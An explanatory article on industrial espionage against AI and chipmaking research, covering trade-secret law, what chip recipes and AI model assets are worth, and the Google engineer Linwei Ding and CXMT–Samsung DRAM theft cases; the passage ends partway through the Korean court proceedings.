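# Industrial espionage against AI and semiconductor research, and how states defend against it

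## What is stolen in chipmaking and AI, and what it is worth

Industrial espionage means taking a company's or laboratory's confidential information without the right to it, usually to benefit a competitor or a foreign state. In semiconductors and artificial intelligence, employees copy files before they leave for a new job, firms hire a rival's engineers for what they know, suppliers pass on what their customers have told them, and hackers break into networks. A newer method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own AI model on the outputs of someone else's. Governments treat this as a security matter as well as a commercial one, because advanced chips and AI models have military uses and few companies can make either. Their defences include criminal law, sanctions, security standards and the vetting of researchers.

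### Trade secrets and lawful learning

Most of what thieves take in these industries is legally a trade secret. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any information can qualify, including designs, processes, formulas and computer code. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, lists three requirements. The information must be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the great majority of countries apply the same three conditions. TRIPS, a World Trade Organization agreement, sets them as a minimum.

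None of the three elements is absolute. A chipmaker can share a secret with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement and still have a secret. A new combination of public facts can qualify, so an AI training method assembled from published techniques may be a trade secret. A record of failures can also qualify, since a competitor who sees it can avoid repeating them. Reasonable protection depends on the size of the company and the value of the information, so a start-up need not match a large firm's defences. But an owner who takes no precautions has no trade secret. Because no office registers trade secrets, the owner has to prove all three elements in court.

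Trade-secret law forbids certain ways of getting information but, unlike a patent, does not give the owner a monopoly on it. Under the United States Code, theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper means, while reverse engineering and independent discovery are not. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from the American Bar Association's handbook on economic espionage, describes reverse engineering as examining an item to learn how it works and then making a duplicate or something better, without access to the plans. A company may therefore buy a rival's chip, strip it layer by layer and study it under a microscope, although patents may still stop it from selling a copy. It may also read the rival's published papers.

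Theft is harder to identify when a company hires a competitor's engineer. According to the Ninth Circuit, the skills and abilities that an engineer develops in a job are not trade secrets, but facts the engineer has memorised can be. An engineer who has become good at diagnosing faults in a production line can use that ability at any company, but may not be free to use the exact temperatures and gas mixtures of a former employer's line, even without having copied a page. The new employer is also liable, according to WIPO, if it knew that the information was misappropriated or was grossly negligent in failing to know.

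Smuggling finished chips is a different offence from stealing trade secrets. A trader who ships restricted AI processors to a forbidden buyer breaks export-control law, but the manufacturer has lost no secret and has usually been paid. The buyer gets a fixed number of chips but not the ability to make more.

### What goes into a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc on which a factory builds many chips at once by adding patterned layers. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it (lithography) and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. Other steps change how the silicon conducts electricity, or clean and measure the wafer. The cycle then repeats. *How microchips are made*, a primer from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, gives a total of hundreds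 of steps and up to 100 layers, which must align to within nanometres (billionths of a metre). KLA, which makes inspection equipment, counts thousands of steps across potentially hundreds of machines, presumably because it divides the work more finely.

The process recipe is the ordered set of those steps, with the settings and materials for each. A good recipe is valuable because it raises yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a chip passes through 1,000 steps and each one leaves it undamaged 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of chips survive (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If the figure for each step rises to 99.99%, about 90% survive, and the factory has more than twice as many chips to sell from the same machines and wafers.

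Real defects are less regular than that. According to ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, one speck of dust on the chip pattern can ruin hundreds of chips before anyone notices. Manufacturers also rescue imperfect chips by switching off the bad parts. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia ships every A100 and H100, two widely used AI processors, with about 10% of the chip disabled.

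Names such as "2-nanometre" identify a generation of process technology. They once corresponded roughly to a physical dimension on the chip, but no longer do. Transistors on a "2-nanometre" chip are tens of nanometres apart. Each manufacturer chooses its own labels, so two companies' "2-nanometre" recipes are different, and neither would work unchanged in the other's factory.

Memory chips have their own recipes. A computer's main working memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Making billions of identical cells to hold these charges, each tall, narrow and reliable, is a specialised manufacturing problem. AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM chips, connecting them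 vertically and placing the stack beside the processor. To make HBM, a thief needs both the DRAM recipe and the methods for thinning, stacking and bonding the chips.

Which secrets a company holds depends on whether it designs chips, makes them, or both. Intel and Samsung do both. Nvidia only designs them, and foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture other companies' designs under contract. The design of an AI processor and the process for making it therefore often belong to different companies.

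A recipe consists of documents and machine files, and a person can carry a good part of it on a portable drive. But engineers still have to adjust the settings to their own machines, and much of their skill in doing so is tacit knowledge, which documents do not fully capture. Building the machines also takes tacit knowledge. Silicon Canals, a European technology publication, describes ASML's deeper skill as making parts from separate companies work as one system, in which changing one component can require adjustments to several others. Someone who stole the drawings of a single component would still have most of that work to do.

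### What an AI developer holds

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the asset a thief needs the least tacit knowledge to use. Whoever steals them has a working model straight away, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report for the research organisation RAND. The thief still needs processors to run it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. That is a lot to send out of a company's network unnoticed, though a portable drive can hold it. Developers can keep the file on a limited set of servers.

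Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on a less tangible asset, algorithmic insights. These are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as ways to train a model, refine it after the main training run, or run it more cheaply. An insight may take a few sentences to explain or tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, and it may exist in a repository, a slide deck, a chat channel and several people's heads at once. The researchers found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

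Training data is bulkier. The Pile, a public text collection from 2020, was 800 gigabytes, and leading developers have since moved to heavily processed and often synthetic data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho. A finished dataset is kept in storage systems, and a competent team can train on it without the people who made it. The know-how for choosing, cleaning and generating the data is an algorithmic insight, and a copy of the dataset reveals only part of it.

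Some developers also design their own chips and write the software that runs their data centres. The Justice Department's indictment of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding listed secrets about Google's AI processors, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the material ran to more than 2,000 pages. That is a small volume, and engineers need access to it for their daily work. But a chip design is useful only to someone who can get the chip made, and the software is suited to one company's machines. A thief with different hardware would learn a good deal about how Google solved certain problems but would have to solve some of them again.

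### What the insights are worth

Researchers can roughly estimate the value of algorithmic insights from the computing they save. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, or eight times over two years. At that rate, a developer whose insights were two years ahead could do with $100 million of computing what would cost everyone else $800 million.

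The eight is a historical average from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the two-year advantage could be anywhere from about 3.3 to 28 times. The study measured only the main training run, leaving out later refinement. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho, who also led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year with refinement included, and an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also concedes a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that the growth rate in the 2024 paper could be as much as nine times too high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a rate of around threefold a year, but it measured the falling price of running models.

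A more basic problem with treating eight times as the value of a theft is that Ho and colleagues took most of their data from published papers. Much of the progress they measured was therefore already public, and a thief gains only from what is still unpublished.

The saving also depends on how much computing power the thief has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with individual improvements removed, and compared transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Earlier research had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times, but they could account for less than 100 times at small scale. They attribute the rest to gains that appear only in large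 training runs, which is an extrapolation, since their experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the largest scale they discuss. If it holds, a group with a few hundred processors would gain much less from a frontier laboratory's methods than a company with tens of thousands. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a more extreme model, in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outpace the available compute.

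A thief needs more than compute to use a stolen insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add data and engineering talent, but note that a thief who lacks them might sell the insight to someone better equipped. Some insights give an advantage for years, and others for only weeks before somebody else finds them. For a buyer who can use it, an insight such as a better training method can be worth more than a stolen model's weights, because it improves every model the buyer trains afterwards, while the stolen model will become outdated.

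### Who takes them

Rival firms steal to save time and money. Suppliers see their customers' secrets through normal business and may be tempted to use them to win other customers. Individuals steal to impress a new employer, found a company or sell what they have. State-backed companies compete commercially with government support; under the United States Code, a firm is a "foreign instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Intelligence services can add wiretaps, extortion and planted job candidates. RAND's five security levels for AI developers range from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable of these services.

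A single theft can look like several of these categories. Many thefts have no proven state sponsor, and neither a thief's nationality nor his plan to build a company in a country that would welcome the technology shows who he was working for. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage is trade-secret theft committed with the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge upheld the theft counts but acquitted him of the espionage counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding was appealing the remaining conviction when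 the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

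## An employee who copied files: the Google case and United States law

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He had grown up in China, taken a master's degree in California and worked at two American chip-design companies, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. At Google he worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he also signed an agreement to keep Google's secrets and to take no outside work related to its business.

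### From job hunt to start-up

In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, who later put him in touch with six companies. One rejected him for lack of experience in developing graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI models). Another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because its systems were so self-contained. In May 2022 he had a call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a data privacy start-up. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files of Google material to a personal cloud account. In June Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By July he had uploaded nearly 600 files in total.

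Ding copied the contents of Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as new documents and uploaded those instead of the original files. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive material, such as a document's author and original folder. Ding's lawyers said he took notes on everything and wanted to remember his work. The application also contained his summary of a self-help book, which is consistent with that explanation.

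Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors claimed 105 of the documents as trade secrets and sorted them into seven categories, five on Google's AI chips and supercomputers and two on its custom network card.

In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding put this off until he was back in China. When Yuan asked whether the material was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. This was only partly right, because the law can also protect memorised secrets. Ding also still worked at Google and had hundreds of the documents in his own account.

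Ding was in China from late October 2022 to March 2023. He and Yuan planned to buy many AI processors and build a supercomputer for training language models, and in April they pitched the idea to several well-known investment firms. None invested, and one complained that the pitch left out many technical points. Prosecutors later told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

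Ding left Rongshu at the end of April and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology (Zhisuan). It proposed to sell software for making thousands of AI chips work as one computer, which was similar to his work at Google. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors alleged that he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee, created a fake email account in the executive's name and answered MiraclePlus's enquiry himself. MiraclePlus accepted him and took 7% of the company.

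His recorded dealings with Chinese state bodies date from that autumn. In November 2023 he met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan on certain conditions. He also met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan. On 24 November he presented the company to investors in Beijing, using a slide that listed a state-owned supercomputer maker among its prospective customers. A few days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Around the start of December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. Chinese authorities use such programmes to attract researchers and engineers from abroad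 with salaries, research funds and other support.

### How Google noticed

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, and the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, and the investigator closed the case without finding the 1,255 documents in the first account. Later that month Ding downloaded them to his own computer. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December.

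A few days later somebody outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access, went through his network history and found a year of uploads. Its cameras had recorded another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. According to the Department of Justice, Google had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and network connection are in different places, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch. Google's software was recording six million uploads and downloads a day. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

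### Two offences in one Act

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 a new indictment raised the total to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both offences, which appear in sections 1832 (theft) and 1831 (economic espionage) of the federal criminal code.

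| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
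| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner | No such element |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such element |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Section 1831 is in some ways the easier charge to prove, because it has no commerce or injury element and a broader notion of benefit, but the link to a foreign government can be difficult to establish. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated his actions and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. District Judge Vince Chhabria refused. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship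 nor disclosure, and that the benefit to the government can be strategic, tactical or reputational.

Chhabria thought the case could go to trial because an internal memo showed that Zhisuan was marketing its services to public universities and city governments. But prosecutors had also argued that Ding knew of China's national AI policies and wanted to advance them. Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself, through an opportunity the state was offering. Prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the Chinese government, not just to China as a country.

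### The trial

The trial opened in January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. Such wide access seems to conflict with the indictment, which alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. The government could also point to locked buildings, logged file transfers, signed confidentiality agreements and regular training. The jury had to mark which of the documents were trade secrets, and it convicted Ding on all seven categories. The verdict sets no precedent, but it suggests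 that a company can give a very large staff access to a secret and keep its legal protection if it binds them to confidentiality and takes other precautions.

The two sides also disagreed about what the documents were worth. A defence expert testified that it was very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The government's experts said the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. These opinions are closer than they sound, since documents can save a competent team years of work without being enough to build the whole system. For a conviction, the information only had to be valuable because it was secret.

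Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone. His lawyers told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that the government was asking them to speculate about what he would have done with them. But under section 1832, taking a document can be a crime even if it is never used, if the thief meant it to bring someone an economic benefit. The best evidence of that intent was Ding's pitches to investors, in which he said that he was one of about ten people in the world who could build such a system, and that he could do it by copying and modifying Google's technology.

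For the espionage counts, prosecutors relied on what Ding had written about China. He had circulated a presentation that cited the Chinese government's AI plans, and his application to the talent programme promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. According to the Justice Department, the evidence also showed that he intended to help two government-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Ding had told the FBI that he took the notes only for his career, but the jurors never heard this. Chhabria had excluded the interview because the agents had not read Ding his rights.

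The prosecutors took care to separate the case from suspicion of Chinese people in general. One told the jury that it is not a crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, four years earlier, after a series of mostly failed cases against academics. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria had said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

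The jury deliberated for about three hours and on 29 January convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He postponed his decision on the espionage counts.

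All fourteen counts covered the same period, which ended on 17 April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in working with the Chinese state came from September to December of that year. Theft requires guilty intent at the time of the taking, so prosecutors needed either to show that Ding already meant to benefit the Chinese government in spring 2023 or to find a later theft.

Prosecutors tried to do both. At a hearing in May, one said it would be remarkable to hold that no rational juror could believe Ding had been planning his later actions some months before he took them. Chhabria thought this "too great a leap". In June, the government went further and argued that a jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Ding had not yet joined Rongshu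 or founded Zhisuan by then, so the argument relied heavily on hindsight.

Prosecutors also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime. By then Ding had met state companies and applied to the talent programme, so intent would have been much easier to show. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the documents, and that moving them to another device was not a second theft. He also thought the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. One of Ding's lawyers said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

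On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Nothing indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria wrote that, at most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller reported in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) that Chhabria described the trial as a rare one in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

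Some coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explained that prosecutors had never proved Ding was working for China, but they did not have to, because Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that section 1831 does not require government sponsorship. He had also accepted then that a plan to sell services to public bodies could support the charge. Timing seems to have been a large part of why the charge failed, because a start-up still looking for its first customer leaves little evidence of whom it was meant to serve. The weakness of the plan mattered too. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) attributes the result to timing and, in part, to the defendant's ineptitude.

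Prosecutors might have done better if they had charged Ding with possessing the files in November and December 2023, when he still had them. Section 1831 covers knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret as well as stealing one, but the indictment charged possession under the same dates as the uploads. Prosecutors would still have had to persuade Chhabria that intending to sell services to state bodies meant intending to use those files to benefit the state.

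### The sentence and the appeal

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave the fine as $25,000.

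Each of the seven theft counts carried a maximum of ten years, though judges usually let such terms run at the same time. Federal sentencing guidelines base the recommended term for theft largely on the victim's loss, including loss the thief intended. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause it a financial loss. They therefore put the guideline range at zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They also cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company going. The sentence was heavier than they wanted, but still short for the theft of thousands of pages of secrets about some of the world's most advanced computers.

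Sentences in other cases vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. An Israeli citizen in Arizona who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The technology's military use probably counted against Gong, while a guilty plea usually brings a lighter sentence. If deterrence depends more on the likely sentence than on the maximum, the Act deters less than its penalties suggest.

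By October, Ding was appealing his conviction, and the State Department had sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government can also appeal this kind of acquittal. Because the jury had already convicted, winning the appeal would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. Prosecutors would have to convince the appeal court that a reasonable jury could have found the missing intent from the evidence it heard.

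### An earlier case that succeeded

Fei Ye and Ming Zhong were the first people convicted under section 1831. Federal agents arrested the two engineers at San Francisco airport in November 2001, as they were about to fly to China with chip-design documents in their luggage. They pleaded guilty in December 2006, admitting that they had possessed trade secrets stolen from the American companies Sun Microsystems and Transmeta. They had planned to use the secrets to design a microprocessor for their own company.

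Ye and Zhong's case resembles Ding's in that engineers took design documents from American employers, planned a start-up in China and looked for public money. But Ye and Zhong's plan already included arrangements with the state when the agents stopped them. They admitted that the city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang were to fund their company and receive a share of its profits. This was a specific benefit to specific public bodies, arranged while the defendants held the documents. The two men also admitted the intent, so prosecutors never had to prove it to a jury or defend it before a sceptical judge. Each received about a year in prison, roughly what Ding received for theft alone.

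### Suing instead of prosecuting

A company that discovers a theft cannot make prosecutors bring a case, and it has little control over any case they bring. But since 2016 it has been able to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which added a civil claim to the 1996 law. Before that, trade-secret suits mostly depended on state law. The company has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and does not have to show that any government stood to benefit.

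The remedies are different too. A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty. It can double the award if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, it can have marshals seize the material before the defendant knows of the suit. Speed matters most just after someone has taken the files, because damages cannot make information secret again. But the Act does not let a court stop people from taking a new job merely because of what they know, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence that they are likely to misuse a secret.

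The owner of a trade secret still carries the burden of proof. Comet Technologies, which makes power equipment for chip manufacturing, won $40 million from its competitor XP Power after the trial court told the jury that XP had to show that a competitor could have worked out the secrets by legitimate means. A divided appeal court ruled that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

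Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has sued both a departing engineer and the company that hired him. In August 2025 it sued the engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, soon issued a temporary order restricting his work on generative AI at OpenAI. Civil courts can help most in cases like this one, where the company has evidence that a named person copied files and the harm it fears is about to happen.

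The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had recruited Li and other employees to get xAI's source code and its methods for running data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did as they left, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took.

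## Hiring a rival's engineers

Ding had thousands of pages of documents but only a small start-up to use them in. A company that hires a team of its competitor's engineers can get both the documents and people who know how to use them. This matters especially in chipmaking because a process recipe needs constant adjustment and each engineer tends to know only a few kinds of step well. Hiring is also legal, and engineers may take their general skills wherever they like, so much of what the new employer gains is not stolen. The Korean business daily 이데일리 reported in November that Chinese chip companies were aggressively recruiting experienced foreign engineers, and that employers were finding it hard to protect technology held in people's heads (*삼성 엔지니어 사냥 나선 中…파격지원에 업계 '비상'*, 2026).

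Sometimes the engineer approaches the rival first. A former employee of the memory maker SK Hynix leaked secrets about image sensors while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit, according to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026). *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (Evertiq, 2026) reported that he had downloaded documents from the company's server, then printed or photographed them. The Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence. The largest known case, however, began when a new company needed a whole development team.

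### How CXMT recruited from Samsung

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, is now China's largest maker of DRAM and the fourth largest in the world. Its first two recruits from Samsung arrived that August. One was Kim, a former department head who ran CXMT's first development team. The other was Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung, where he worked out what the equipment for new factories would cost. (Korean courts and newspapers usually give only defendants' surnames.)

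Jeon went to Hefei after an offer from the interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer, according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which retells court reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. CXMT offered the engineers at least twice their Samsung salaries after tax. Investigators found that Jeon received 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) over six years, including a 300 million won signing payment and stock options worth the same amount, according to *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (Lee, 2026). Prosecutors said members of a later team earned three to five times their Samsung pay.

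These sums were small for CXMT. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won developing the technology, an 18-nanometre DRAM process that it introduced in 2016. That is about 550 times what CXMT paid Jeon.

CXMT took steps to hide the hiring. Its executives referred to Samsung by a code name, Yellow Mountain. Some Korean employees joined on paper through a fertiliser company CXMT had set up, and others travelled to Hefei via other cities. Jeon admitted in court that the Korean staff had security instructions, which *항상 주변에 삼성·국정원이 있는지 확인하라* (이, 2026) describes. Staff were to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols over WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them at the border. These precautions suggest that CXMT expected a criminal investigation, although an employer might also hide lawful hiring to avoid a contract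 dispute.

### Twelve sheets of notes

In August 2016 Kim and Jeon presented a plan called Project Hefei to CXMT's executives. According to prosecutors, it scheduled the theft as a stage of product development. CXMT was to get Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. These dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, which draws on a Korean report of leaked court documents.

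CXMT's own first version of the recipe was poor, according to Jeon. Park, an engineer who had worked on the overall design of Samsung's 18-nanometre process, improved it. Investigators found that in September 2016, before leaving Samsung, he copied process information by hand onto 12 sheets of notepaper. Prosecutors say he recorded about 600 steps (Diep Anh, 2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). The notes covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to raise yield, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM.

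Copying by hand is slow, but it leaves no record of a download or upload. Google eventually used its network logs to reconstruct what Ding had done, but Samsung could not have had such logs of Park's notes.

After Park arrived, CXMT completed its own recipe quickly and then hardly changed the order of the steps. Prosecutors also pointed to a jump in the number of steps, from 536 to 615, after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Jeon said he had only suspected a leak when he saw the increase, but he admitted that Kim had told him to be especially careful with the new version.

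The secret lasted about six years. In 2022, investigators looking into a separate leak of technology from a Korean equipment maker, in which Kim was involved, searched a server and found a PowerPoint file with photographs of Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe. Park complained to Jeon that he had told people not to take pictures. He then disappeared and is now a fugitive in China, wanted through Interpol.

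### Making the recipe work

CXMT also had to adapt Samsung's recipe to its own machines. Its engineers could learn from the notes which steps they needed and what result to aim for, which would spare them many failed experiments. They still had to test each step and then the whole sequence.

Prosecutors say a second team did this work, and in October 2025 they charged its leader, Yang, and two other members. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that prosecutors accuse the team of analysing Samsung's designs and testing the technology until CXMT could mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023. CXMT was the first Chinese company to do so and the fourth in the world. The 2023 date was about five years later than the one in the Project Hefei plan. If prosecutors are right about both dates, CXMT still needed years of work even with the recipe and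 a large team of Samsung engineers.

The long development makes it hard to assign responsibility to individuals. 진 (2026) reported in *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형* that two members of the team, Lee and Kang, deny the charges. Lee was responsible for lithography. His lawyer argued that other defendants had the lithography equipment data before Lee joined, and that no email, message, USB record or file property showed him handling the files in the indictment. Jeon testified as a prosecution witness that he had never heard of anyone else reviewing the lithography data in Lee's place. Kang's lawyer said that Kang had drawn diagrams for only the first 309 of the 615 steps, that the diagrams were not very good, and that nobody had tested them in manufacturing.

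Most of the defendants say they did not know that anyone had obtained the recipe illegally. They say former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memories. This is plausible for some of the recipe, because an engineer who has run a step for years will remember a good deal about it, and experienced people from every part of a production line could reconstruct much of the sequence. But they are much less likely to have remembered hundreds of exact settings.

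At his first trial, Jeon said that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said he thought this was impossible. He also testified that he was "100% certain" CXMT was using Samsung's recipe, because in 2018 it placed a 1.5 trillion won equipment order that would have made no sense without a recipe sure to work. The order is evidence that CXMT trusted its recipe, but only weak evidence that the recipe was Samsung's. The notes and the photographs are stronger evidence of copying.

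### What the courts have decided

On 23 December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul announced the indictment of ten people over the leak, five of them in custody. They had charged some of them earlier, including Jeon in May. Kim's separate case had begun in January 2024.

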